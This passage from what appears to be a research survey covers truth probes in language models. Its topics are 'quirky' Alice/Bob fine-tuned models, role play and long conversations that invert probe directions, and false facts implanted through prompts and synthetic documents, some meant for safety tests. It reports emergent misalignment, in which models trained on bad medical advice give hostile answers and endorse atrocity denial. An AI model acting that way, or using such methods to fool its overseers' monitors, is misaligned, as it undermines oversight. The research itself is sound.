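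In the third experiment, the prompt described Alice's habits but did not give her opinion on the text in question. The task was to pick the topic of a short passage from two choices, and half the passages were about companies. In three worked examples, Alice answered correctly about an album but wrongly about two companies, because she is an anti-capitalist and avoids saying "Company". On new passages about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. The two standard methods stayed accurate. T5-FLAN-XXL was unaffected, and T5-11B did not do the task well enough for its results to be very informative.

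Each experiment has a complication that weakens its support for the speaker reading. Farquhar and colleagues note that the second result could also arise if the probe only detects whether the word after "I think it is" matches the word after "Alice thinks it is". The prompt says that everyone copies Alice, so the "I" who answers presumably shares her view, and a probe that tracked that view would give the same scores as one that only detected matching words.

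In the third experiment, the prompt explains that Alice knows when a text is about a company but refuses to say so. A direction that encoded her beliefs would still give the correct topic, so the probes that reproduced her wrong answers seem to track what she would say. The contrast pairs also make "true" ambiguous, because they have the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'". For a passage about a company, that sentence is true exactly when Choice 1 is the wrong topic, so a probe that tracked the literal truth of the whole sentence would also reproduce Alice's wrong answers.

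Another experiment used TruthfulQA without a planted feature. The label-free methods did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and not fall for common myths, whether or not it attributed them to a Professor Smith. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such wording should not matter if the methods detect knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the instructions make Chinchilla judge the answers more carefully, which would make its knowledge easier to find.

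### Bob's wrong answers

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, led by Alex Mallen, fine-tuned (trained further) eight open-weight models on each of 12 tasks. The largest was a 12-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family. Each of the 96 resulting models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob.

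Bob's mistakes follow simple rules. When he checks addition, he raises the first digit of the correct sum by one, so he counts 23 + 45 = 78 as true and 23 + 45 = 68 as false. He assumes the largest city in a region is its capital, and he counts a product review as positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. On many questions his rule happens to give the right answer.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's contexts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn either. In Bob's contexts, a probe that learned the output would give Bob's answers, while one that learned the correct answer would still give Alice's.

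In a harder version of the test, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the SmartVault problem, in which people can label only the simple cases. Arithmetic with larger numbers counted as harder, for example, as did questions about smaller cities. To score the probes, they calculated

share of the gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

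The floor and ceiling are both AUROCs measured against the correct answers. The floor is for a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling is for a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts. In the harder test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method averaged 0.79, about three-quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

| Probe | Trained on Alice, tested on Bob | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones |
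|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means on the question alone | 76% | 69% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% |

The probes still predicted Alice's answers in Bob's contexts even when Mallen and colleagues counted only the questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. Similarly, probes trained on Bob's answers in his own contexts did not switch to predicting the model's correct output when applied to Alice's contexts.

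The main experiments fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that makes only a small adjustment to the weights. Fine-tuning all the weights instead made little difference, lowering the average share recovered in the harder test from 56% to 53%. More capable models gave better results, although all the models tested are far smaller than current frontier models.

### Middle layers and late layers

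In Bob's contexts, probes from the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those from later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Burns and colleagues had seen a hint of this in UnifiedQA. The misleading prefix did not reduce the probe's accuracy in the first half of the network, but it lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5% in the half that produces the answer.

Late layers still encode the correct answer in Bob's contexts. A final-layer probe trained on those contexts with correct labels reached an AUROC of about 0.86 on his hard questions, almost the same as for Alice's. Probes trained on Alice's contexts must therefore fail on Bob's in late layers because the model encodes the correct answer along a different direction for Bob, much as it does for negated statements in early layers.

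Someone looking for a truthful probe cannot choose the layer by testing probes in Bob's contexts, since the aim is to catch errors that nobody has labelled. Mallen and colleagues use the earliest layer at which the probe reaches at least 95% of its best improvement over guessing in Alice's contexts. If the best AUROC is 0.90, they use the first layer to reach 0.88. All the percentages in the table come from layers chosen this way.

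The best layers for reading the correct answer may not be the best for changing the model's output. In a steering test, Mallen and colleagues reflected each activation to the opposite side of the average:

h′ = h − 2[w·(h − μ)]w

Here μ is the average activation and w has length 1. The difference of means affected the output much more than the other directions they tried, but its effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where it transferred best between characters. They suggest that errors introduced there may build up over the remaining layers.

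### Why the results point different ways

Labels account for part of the difference. Training on correct labels penalizes a probe for following Alice's opinion when she is wrong, while label-free training does not. But contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, also did fairly well on the quirky models, so labels cannot be the full explanation.

The training examples matter at least as much. Farquhar and colleagues trained on prompts in which Alice's opinion was random, so the method could pick up either her opinion or the content of the review, and it picked up whichever was more prominent. Mallen's team trained on contexts in which the speaker was always right, so following the speaker and following the facts led to the same direction. When they instead gave contrast-consistent search all of the unlabelled questions, including Bob's, the share it recovered on his hard questions fell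 from 54% to 15%, even though they used correct answers to decide which end of the direction was "true". The method did better without using its main advantage, the freedom to train on unlabelled cases.

| | No labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion stated at random in the prompt | recovers Alice's opinion | recovers the content of the review |
| Trained habit, probe trained where the speaker is right | recovers 54% of the gap | recovers 75% |
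| Trained habit, probe trained on both speakers | recovers 15% | not part of this comparison |

The second and third rows refer to Bob's hard questions, and the labelled result in the second row is for the best method.

The disagreement also enters the model in different ways. Alice's opinion appears in the text the model reads, close to the answer and in the same words, whereas Bob's name only cues a habit the model learned in training, so the model has to work out his answer itself. It may well compute the ordinary answer first and then apply Bob's rule, which would explain why the middle layers favour the truth. A small adjustment to the weights might produce this order, but a model that had learned from the start to write as many different people might not work the same way.

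A useful experiment that is still missing would combine the two designs by training a probe with labels on ordinary film reviews, then applying it unchanged to prompts containing Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues trained their labelled probe on prompts that already included her opinion, so its success does not show whether a truth direction learned from other data would be unaffected by it.

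Prominent distractions can still mislead label-free methods. In the quirky Mistral-7B models, varying the style and wording of the prompts lowered contrast-consistent search's recovered share from 67% to −1%, but the best labelled probe's only from 87% to 83%. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing distracting features from the activations before training the probe. Schouten and Bloem change the objective to measure consistency relative to how much the activations vary. The new objective removes the dependence on random starting weights, but a prominent opinion that reverses within each pair would still satisfy it.

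Methods that train the model itself without labels have the same limit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task where the better of two poems is defined as the one that mentions the sun. The paper's method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems would lead to that rule.

Labels on easy questions don't fully solve the problem either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods and methods that train on easy tasks to do well on hard ones. They built datasets in which some other feature was more prominent than truth, one answer was more common than the other, or some questions had no well-defined answer. No method did reliably well on any of these, and combining the two approaches helped only partly. The 75%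 recovered in the quirky models should therefore be taken as a result from fairly favourable data.

### The speaker reading and the belief reading

In the simplest version of the speaker reading, one direction encodes the current speaker's answer, whoever that is. A direction found in Alice's contexts should then give Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. In the quirky models' middle layers it does not, which is evidence against this version. In later layers it sometimes does, but a direction that matches the model's output there may encode what the model is about to say rather than what Bob believes.

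The strength of this evidence against the speaker reading depends on whether the model represents Bob as believing his answers. Some prompts ask "Does Bob think that" a certain city is a capital, which encourages the model to represent his opinion. Others give an equation followed only by his name. A character with a biography and a coherent view of the world might influence the direction more, which role-play experiments can test.

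Belief is the more natural explanation for the middle-layer results, since the models had to produce the correct answers for Alice and seem to still compute them when answering for Bob. But if a model stores both characters' answers in every context, as the transfer in both directions suggests, a probe trained on Alice's answers may have found "what Alice would say". This would look the same as belief because Alice is always right. It would help to fine-tune a model so that Alice makes mistakes on one topic, then check whether probes trained on her answers about other topics reproduce those mistakes.

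The experiments do not separate belief from truth or common opinion, because the models can generally answer the questions that Bob gets wrong, and people do not commonly believe that 23 + 45 is 78.

Researchers also disagree about how many speakers a model can keep track of. Burns hoped that models would have only a few truth-like features, so that people could list them and work out which one was the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, including the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Mallen and colleagues doubt that activations have room for all of these beliefs in every context, though their own models had to keep track of only two speakers. Both groups could be right if a model represents a person's beliefs mainly when that person is relevant to the text. The model's own beliefs would then be easier to find in plain statements than in conversations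 where someone else's view matters.

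## Role play and long conversations: does the direction follow the character?

Two studies from 2026 tested truth probes on fuller characters than the quirky models' Bob, and their results seem to conflict. When models played Charles Darwin and other historical figures, truth probes scored the figures' false beliefs only slightly higher than before. In long conversations about consciousness or chakras, a truth probe on Google's Gemma 3 began to score false answers on those subjects higher than true ones.

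### Putting a model into character

Sturgeon and colleagues chose historical figures because it is hard to say what an invented character such as Voldemort thinks is true, whereas we know roughly what an educated Victorian believed about light. Ten of their 15 main characters are real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and the other five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. Four of the categories are defined by whether a claim is true today and whether the character would have accepted it.

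| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | era-believed: the aether transmits light | era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | era-true: species evolve by natural selection | era-disbelieved: the continents drift |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false claims.

They put the models into character in four ways. The simplest was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which described the character's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. Another method gave the model up to 32 questions about the character's life, with first-person answers, but never named the character. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers that another model had written in character. The most extensive method, Open Character Training, uses a short account of the character's voice and outlook. It trains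 the model to prefer answers that fit this account over its own out-of-character answers, then trains it on descriptions of itself as the character.

When Sturgeon and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for its name, birthplace and occupation, it answered as the character every time with the system prompt and 98% of the time after fine-tuning. With biographical facts alone, it did so only half the time, and mainly when the character was a famous person.

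### How far the scores moved

The probes were logistic regressions trained on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements. Sturgeon and colleagues scaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model, in case fine-tuning had changed the truth direction.

Fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the scores of era-believed claims by 0.05 in Llama and by 0.04 in a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. In Llama these claims must have scored about 0.38 before the training, so their final score of 0.43 is not a sign that the training produced half-belief. Era-true claims scored 0.86.

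In the four-label sum from the first section, role play changes only the speaker's label. If the four vectors are at right angles, a rise of 0.05 means that the speaker's belief accounts for only about 5% of the difference in score between a plain true statement and a plain false one.

To compare all four methods, they calculated a "protection gap":

gap = (change in era-believed score) − (change in era-false score)

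At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.86 with the system prompt, 0.93 after fine-tuning, 0.46 with biographical facts and 0.56 after character training. These are raw probe scores, so they are not comparable with the 0.05 above. The gap was positive for all 15 characters with the system prompt, so the character has some influence.

At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the scores of era-believed claims (the character's own errors) by 0.91, era-false claims by 1.88 and even era-true claims by 1.61. The gap is positive because the scores of era-believed claims fell the least, not because the model moved towards accepting them.

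Much of the gap is also not specific to the character. At layer 30, it was 0.88 with 32 facts from the character's life, 0.67 with facts from other characters' lives, and about 0.35 with encyclopaedia facts about unrelated subjects. Biographies of people from the past may make old-fashioned claims fit better. In Qwen, however, only the right character's facts gave a positive average gap, though the estimates were noisy.

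These layer-30 results also call for caution because the probe was trained on plain text, while the role play used a chat format. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the probe still separated true from false statements in that format. In Llama, it performed at chance in layers 24 to 30 but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, so the layer-56 gaps are better evidence.

### Endorsement and truth at right angles

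Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe for endorsement, which separated era-believed from era-false claims with 95.2% accuracy. If the truth direction encoded only what the character would endorse, the probe's direction should point the same way. But the cosine between the two directions was −0.003, closer to zero than it would usually be for two random directions.

Ying and colleagues showed that a low cosine can be misleading, but here the scores support the same conclusion. The truth probe's average score was 0.41 for era-true claims, −1.10 for era-believed claims and −0.97 for era-false claims, so errors the characters would endorse scored slightly lower than errors they would reject.

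These scores look like those of a model that is not playing a character, since the two kinds of false claim scored almost the same without a character and separated during role play. The near-zero cosine is therefore good evidence that the truth direction does not represent "what people used to believe". It is weaker evidence about a speaker's beliefs, because the model may not have been speaking as Darwin. The endorsement probe may also have learned a difference in style, since the era-believed claims are superseded theories and many of the era-false claims are fabrications.

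### Training that moves the direction further

Character training had a larger effect than ordinary fine-tuning. In Llama, the scores of era-believed claims rose relative to those of era-false ones by 0.12 at layer 30 and 0.20 at layer 56, on the scale from 0 to 1. The training also lowered the scores of era-disbelieved claims, which none of the lighter methods did. When Sturgeon and colleagues tested the model's answers, the character-trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

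The size of the shift depends on how it is measured. The figure of 0.20 comes from a probe retrained on the new model. The original probe gives 0.04, and the original direction with new reference points for "true" and "false" gives 0.39. All three are positive, but they differ too much to show whether the character's errors moved a little or a lot.

The largest shifts came from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Sturgeon and colleagues used models trained on bad medical advice, which gave harmful or hostile answers to 6–13% of open-ended questions, while the original models gave none. The researchers then scored false statements in 13 categories, including crime, conspiracy theories and ordinary facts.

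| False statements | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying historical atrocities | +0.41 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| Praising those responsible for atrocities | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Conspiracy theories | +0.18 | +0.02 | +0.16 |
| Endorsing violence | +0.16 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| Simple facts, such as capital cities | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Bad medical advice contains nothing about the Holocaust, so the models can't have learned these claims directly from the training data. The training also rotated the truth direction, whose cosine with the original was 0.58 in Llama, compared with 0.97 after fine-tuning on a historical figure, though the 0.97 was measured at an earlier layer. The rotation does not explain the rise, because the original models' probes, applied unchanged, gave even larger increases for atrocity denial (about 0.5 in all three models).

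Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment changes what a model treats as true, whereas ordinary role play mainly changes its output. The models' behaviour partly supports this. In tests borrowed from Slocum and colleagues, Llama defended its false claims when challenged 56% of the time after emergent misalignment, 62% after character training and 14% after fine-tuning on a historical figure.

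However, the paper's headline comparison is between a rise of 0.28 for emergent misalignment and 0.05 for role play, and the 0.28 averages only the two categories that rose most. The average for Llama across all 13 categories is 0.11, which is still more than 0.05 but no more than the rise from character training. The misaligned models also defended false statements about simple facts, even though the probe scores for those statements had hardly changed, so some of their firmness is probably a general tendency to stick to what they have said.

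The shift does not have to be a change of belief either. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* describes an argument by Joshi and colleagues (2024) that models learn clusters of truthful and untruthful personas from their training text. On that view, bad medical advice could push a model towards a malicious persona, along with that persona's opinions about history. The speaker reading can therefore also explain the result, if this persona influences the activations more than Darwin does.

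### Conversations that reverse the probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a much stronger effect in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They tested the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on yes-or-no questions, pairing each question with both possible answers and recording the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply. Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and others were about the subject of a particular conversation.

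Their measure of how well the probe separates the answers is the factuality margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, a⁻ is the other answer, and the sum runs over all questions. If "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it subtracts 3. A negative total means the probe is inverted.

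A simple prompt inverted the first version of the probe. The user said it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples followed. After this exchange, false answers to new science questions scored higher than true ones. The same happened to a direction for ethics. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. For the later experiments, they therefore added opposite-day questions to the training data, with the factually correct answers still labelled as true. The new direction had to mark the true answer even when the model was told to give the false one.

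They then put two existing conversations into Gemma's context as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both, but the margin for questions about the conversation's subject became negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way.

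| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The "correct" answers about consciousness are debatable, because not everyone would agree with Lampinen and colleagues that the model has no subjective experiences (qualia). The researchers included the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous. The reversal appeared there too, and also when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation.

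### Arguments, stories and steering

Lampinen and colleagues also used a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. A change of belief could explain a reversal that builds up over a conversation, but it is hard to see how a model could sincerely change its mind with every message. They take the swings as a sign that the direction follows the role, not the model's knowledge.

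Scores could also recover quickly. The researchers added an exchange to the end of the chakra conversation in which the user asks for a review of the earlier answers and the model criticises them. This undid much of the shift, although the margin for chakra questions did not become clearly positive again. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, even though the model still answered about 95% of them correctly.

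Science fiction had much less effect. When Gemma's context included a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores of related answers hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness did. It seems to matter whether the model itself appears to have made the claim, since putting a claim into the context is evidently not enough to change the scores much.

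Steering can go wrong for the same reason. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token just before the answer that predicts whether the true answer is "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "No". On consciousness, the effect was similar before and after, so a developer could test an intervention in one long conversation and still find that it has the opposite effect in another. This direction comes from a different position in the text than the reversed directions, so the experiment doesn't show whether those directions influence what the model says.

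### Earlier sentences as evidence

Even without role play, a single earlier sentence can shift a probe's output. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) placed premises before statements whose truth depends on them. One example uses a school science question about when New York has its shortest days. The model reads the premise that December falls during the winter there, then a sentence asserting that a particular answer is correct or incorrect.

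They distinguish three things a probe might measure. A prior belief does not depend on the premise. A conditional belief assumes the premise is true. A marginal belief depends on the model's own judgement of the premise, so it should be the same whether the text labels the premise correct or incorrect.

In Llama-2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave the statements an average probability of 0.50. A supporting premise raised this to 0.78 and a contradicting one lowered it to 0.24, so the probe was not measuring a prior belief. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where probes were both accurate and unaffected by premises.

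The probe was not purely logical either. To measure the effect of an irrelevant premise, they compared it with that of a relevant one:

error = |p(with irrelevant premise) − p(alone)| / |p(with relevant premise) − p(alone)|

A value of 0 means the probe ignores irrelevant text. With random characters as the "premise", the value for the same probe was 1.04, so the random characters changed the score about as much as real evidence did. Training with relevant premises lowered this value to about 0.5. When the text called a supporting premise incorrect, the statement's probability rose on average from 0.50 to 0.59, though it should have fallen or stayed the same. Mentioning a supporting fact apparently raises the probability even when the text denies the fact.

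The model seems to use these directions when it combines sentences. In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues moved the activations at a premise away from "true". The probability of a statement that followed from the premise then fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of a statement that contradicted it rose. Many of these small effects could accumulate in a long conversation. Schouten and colleagues also found that the later layers of OLMo-7B-Instruct were more sensitive than those of its base version to whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. Instruction training may teach models to accept earlier assertions as true.

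In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared the truth directions of statements with and without context in four models. The directions were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in middle layers.

### Why the two studies differ

The most important difference is probably what the context discusses. Gemma's scores reversed on the subjects of the conversations but held on generic facts. A prompt that describes Darwin may not mention the aether, in which case the model has to infer what he would think about it. Fine-tuning added little, because every character answered the same 300 questions, such as "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?" Neither method has the model argue for the claims that the probe later scores. If Darwin defended the aether for ten turns, his score for it might rise much further. Sturgeon and colleagues could test this with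 their existing statements.

The subjects also differ: physics and geology are settled and well covered in the training text, whereas questions about a model's inner experience have no agreed answer and the training text on them is mixed. A conversation should more easily change answers that the model has learned less firmly. Questions about chakras have clearer answers than questions about consciousness, but Gemma's accuracy on them started at only 78%, so its answers there were not very reliable either.

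Token position may also matter. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message and read the activation at its last token, while Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answer. On the speaker reading, the relevant speaker for a statement in the user's message is the user, who is talking to Darwin and may not share his views. But the persona study reports that its results did not change significantly when the statements appeared in the model's own reply. That check still used complete declarative sentences, whose wording settles most of their meaning. A bare "Yes" gets its whole meaning from the conversation before it, so it may be more open to influence.

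Differences in probe training explain less. Gemma's scores reversed whether or not the training data included opposite day, and contrast-consistent search did even worse, often failing on generic facts after a long conversation. In the persona study, the shift after fine-tuning was just as small with the Qwen probe, which transferred almost perfectly to the chat format (AUROC 0.99), so poor transfer probably didn't hide a larger shift.

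Model size cannot explain the difference, at least if Gemma is typical. Reversals were clear in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, somewhat weaker at 12 billion and almost absent at 4 billion. By that trend, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, should have shifted the most. The model family might still matter. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day reversal in Qwen3 14B, but that model was near chance on the consciousness questions even without a conversation, so they could not test whether a conversation would reverse its scores.

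The remaining possible explanation is the form of the role play. A prompt that says "You are Charles Darwin" makes the pretence obvious, as a science-fiction story does, and both had weak effects. In the conversations with strong effects, the character was a language model, and in the prompts it had Gemma's own name. Playing a version of itself may affect a model differently from playing Darwin. However, the scripted argument was also a role play, and it produced some of the quickest reversals, so obvious pretence does not always prevent them.

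### Speaker, belief or coherence

The reversals in Gemma fit the speaker reading best. They count against the truth and opinion readings, because neither the facts about chakras nor what people think of them changed during the conversation. The belief reading can explain a change if the model was persuaded, but it can't easily explain a model that switches sides with every message.

The speaker reading fits the historical figures badly. In the four-label sum, a rise of 0.05 means the speaker accounts for about 5% of the score. Gemma's margin could turn negative with the other three labels unchanged only if the speaker's share exceeded 50%. The comparison is rough because the models and question formats differ, but a single fixed set of vectors is unlikely to fit both results. The speaker's influence on the truth direction probably depends on how much of the speaker's view is already in the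 text.

Both groups are cautious about the word "belief". Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence or likelihood. This matters most for era-believed claims, which are plausible falsehoods, whereas the false statements in the probes' training data were simple errors. In Llama, an era-believed claim's score did help predict whether the model would defend it, but the correlation was only 0.21.

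Coherence with the earlier conversation could explain much of this. After the model has praised chakras, another answer in their favour fits what came before. In a two-sided argument, the answer that fits depends on the side being argued. A user could say almost anything to Darwin, so his character would make little difference to how well the user's statement fits. The effect of random characters is harder to explain this way, because they support neither answer.

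The opposite-day control is some evidence against the simplest version, in which the direction tracks only how likely an answer is. Under that prompt, Gemma answered just 12% of general questions correctly, so the true answer was usually the less likely one, and the researchers trained their direction to mark it as true anyway. That training did not carry over to the chakra conversation, where the false answers had a different cause and the direction still reversed.

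## Implanted false facts: separating the model's belief from the truth

A truth direction might encode what is true or what the model believes. These differ only where the model is wrong, so testing the direction on thousands of the model's correct beliefs would not show which one it encodes.

Mistakes that a model already makes are hard to use for separating its belief from the truth. A wrong answer may come from a false belief, a guess, or a failure to use something the model knows. If many people make the same mistake, it is also hard to tell the model's belief from common opinion. It may also be unclear which internal state to call the model's belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) found that models retract an answer only when their internal state during generation represents it as incorrect. This state often disagrees with the knowledge the same model shows on simple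 factual questions. Steering the state changed whether the model retracted, which is some reason to call it a belief, but there is also reason to call the stored knowledge a belief.

Implanting a false fact avoids some of these problems. The experimenter chooses a false claim that few people believe, then trains or prompts the model to accept it. If this works, only the belief label changes in the four-label sum from the first section.

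### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, in four groups of decreasing plausibility.

| Group | Conflict with what the model has learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | none, because the training text ends before the event | "Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in Jan 2025" |
| Before cutoff | contradicts reports of a recent event | "In 2022, Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf" |
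| Subtle | sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge | "Roman concrete self-heals by absorbing atmospheric methane" |
| Egregious | contradicts basic science or history | "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" |

Each false fact came with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. A single sentence would leave out too many of the fact's consequences, such as whether the year is still the same length under an inverse cube law of gravity.

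The study compared three ways of implanting the facts. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit to change the object the model associates with a subject, for example from 350°F to 450°F for the best temperature for baking a cake. The third method was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because otherwise the model tended to bring up the fact in answer to unrelated questions.

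### Three tests of belief depth

Belief depth is how much an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training. Slocum and colleagues measure it by testing whether the model applies the fact in other contexts, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for genuine knowledge.

To test the first, they gave the models tasks in which the fact matters but is not mentioned. A model with the cake fact might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fitted 450°F or 350°F. Prompting and synthetic documents both worked well on these tasks, though less well for egregious facts, and direct editing worked poorly. Some effects were quite remote from the original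 claim. For example, the gravity fact changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets.

In one challenge, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer according to what it actually believed. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the implanted fact for four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept their implanted facts and often argued back, while models given the facts in a prompt often gave in. Qwen3-32B, trained on six of the facts, was about as likely to assert them after 1,200 tokens of reasoning as after none.

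Some implanted facts passed one test and failed another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

### How truth probes scored the implanted facts

For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on layer 35 of the edited model, using 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. This training was not meant to teach the probe about the implanted fact. They then gave it pairs of statements, such as one with cakes baking at 450°F and one with cakes baking at 350°F.

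A pair counted as showing implanted belief only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false. This criterion is fairly strict, since a probe that classified everything as true would score 0%, and one that classified each statement by an independent coin toss would score 25%.

Prompting and synthetic documents both produced high rates for most facts, but not for the most egregious ones. The models' activations therefore changed for both the original fact and its replacement.

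This is strong evidence against the truth reading, even the narrower version in which the direction follows the facts wherever the model has the information to get them right. The prompted model is the clearest case. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the model still had whatever it had learned about cakes, yet the correct temperature scored as false.

The facts from after the cutoff are less useful for this comparison. The model had no information about the real events, so even the truth reading does not predict that it will get them right. The researchers also chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false version, in which the event never happened, was often more plausible to the model before implanting.

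The results for prompted models also count against the view that the probe measures belief. Their behaviour when challenged suggests that they had not given up the original fact, but the probe scored them much like the document-trained models. Perhaps the prompt changed the model's belief and the challenge changed it back. It seems at least as likely that the probe detects what the conversation so far presents as true, since Schouten and colleagues found that a single premise could change a probe's output substantially.

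Synthetic documents may also change what a model expects people to say, not only what it believes. To the model, 40,000 documents that present 450°F as correct are evidence that people commonly say it, so a direction that encoded common opinion might also give the claim a high score. In one transcript, Qwen3-32B acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F, which suggests that a model can distinguish its own belief from common opinion. A probe for what the model expects most people to say would test this better than one transcript.

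### Probes that look for a difference

A standard probe can miss differences between implanted and genuine facts because it is trained only on ordinary true and false statements. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained "adversarial probes" to find any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and used 20 more facts that they did not implant. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested whether it could classify the remaining one.

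The two kinds of probe can disagree about implanted falsehoods. Suppose each activation has two entries, with ordinary true statements at (3, 0), ordinary false ones at (−3, 0) and implanted falsehoods at (3, −2). A standard probe with weights (1, 0) gives the implanted falsehoods a score of 3, the same as the true statements. An adversarial probe with weights (1, 2) still gives ordinary true and false statements 3 and −3, but it gives the implanted falsehoods 3 − 4 = −1 and so classifies them as false.

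| Group | Standard probe, after prompting or document training | Adversarial probe, after document training |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | mostly scored as true | none detected as false |
| Before cutoff | mostly scored as true | two of five detected |
| Subtle | mostly scored as true | detected |
| Egregious | the most egregious scored as false | detected |

The adversarial probes also detected most of the facts that the researchers had implanted by other methods. But the second entry in the example could stand for anything that implanted falsehoods have in common, so this result doesn't show that the model represents these facts as false. Slocum and colleagues found that one adversarial probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have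 detected that style. The researchers included implanted true facts to control for such clues, but documents about true facts need fewer expressions of surprise.

Failure to detect an implanted fact is therefore better evidence that the model believes it than detection is evidence that the model disbelieves it. But most of the undetected facts are about events after the cutoff, where the model had no earlier belief to overcome. The three from before the cutoff are stronger evidence, though three is a small sample.

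### Words of doubt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for disbelief without using a truth probe. They wanted a single model that would accept any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. Developers would then not have to fine-tune a new model for each false belief they want to use in a safety test, such as a model's belief that nobody is testing it.

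Researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, putting each fact in a tag before its documents, then tested the model on new facts given in the prompt. Their belief rate is the fraction of responses that act on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 in the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, it rose on average by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase.

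To look inside the model, they used a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle-layer activation into words. For layer l, it estimates a matrix

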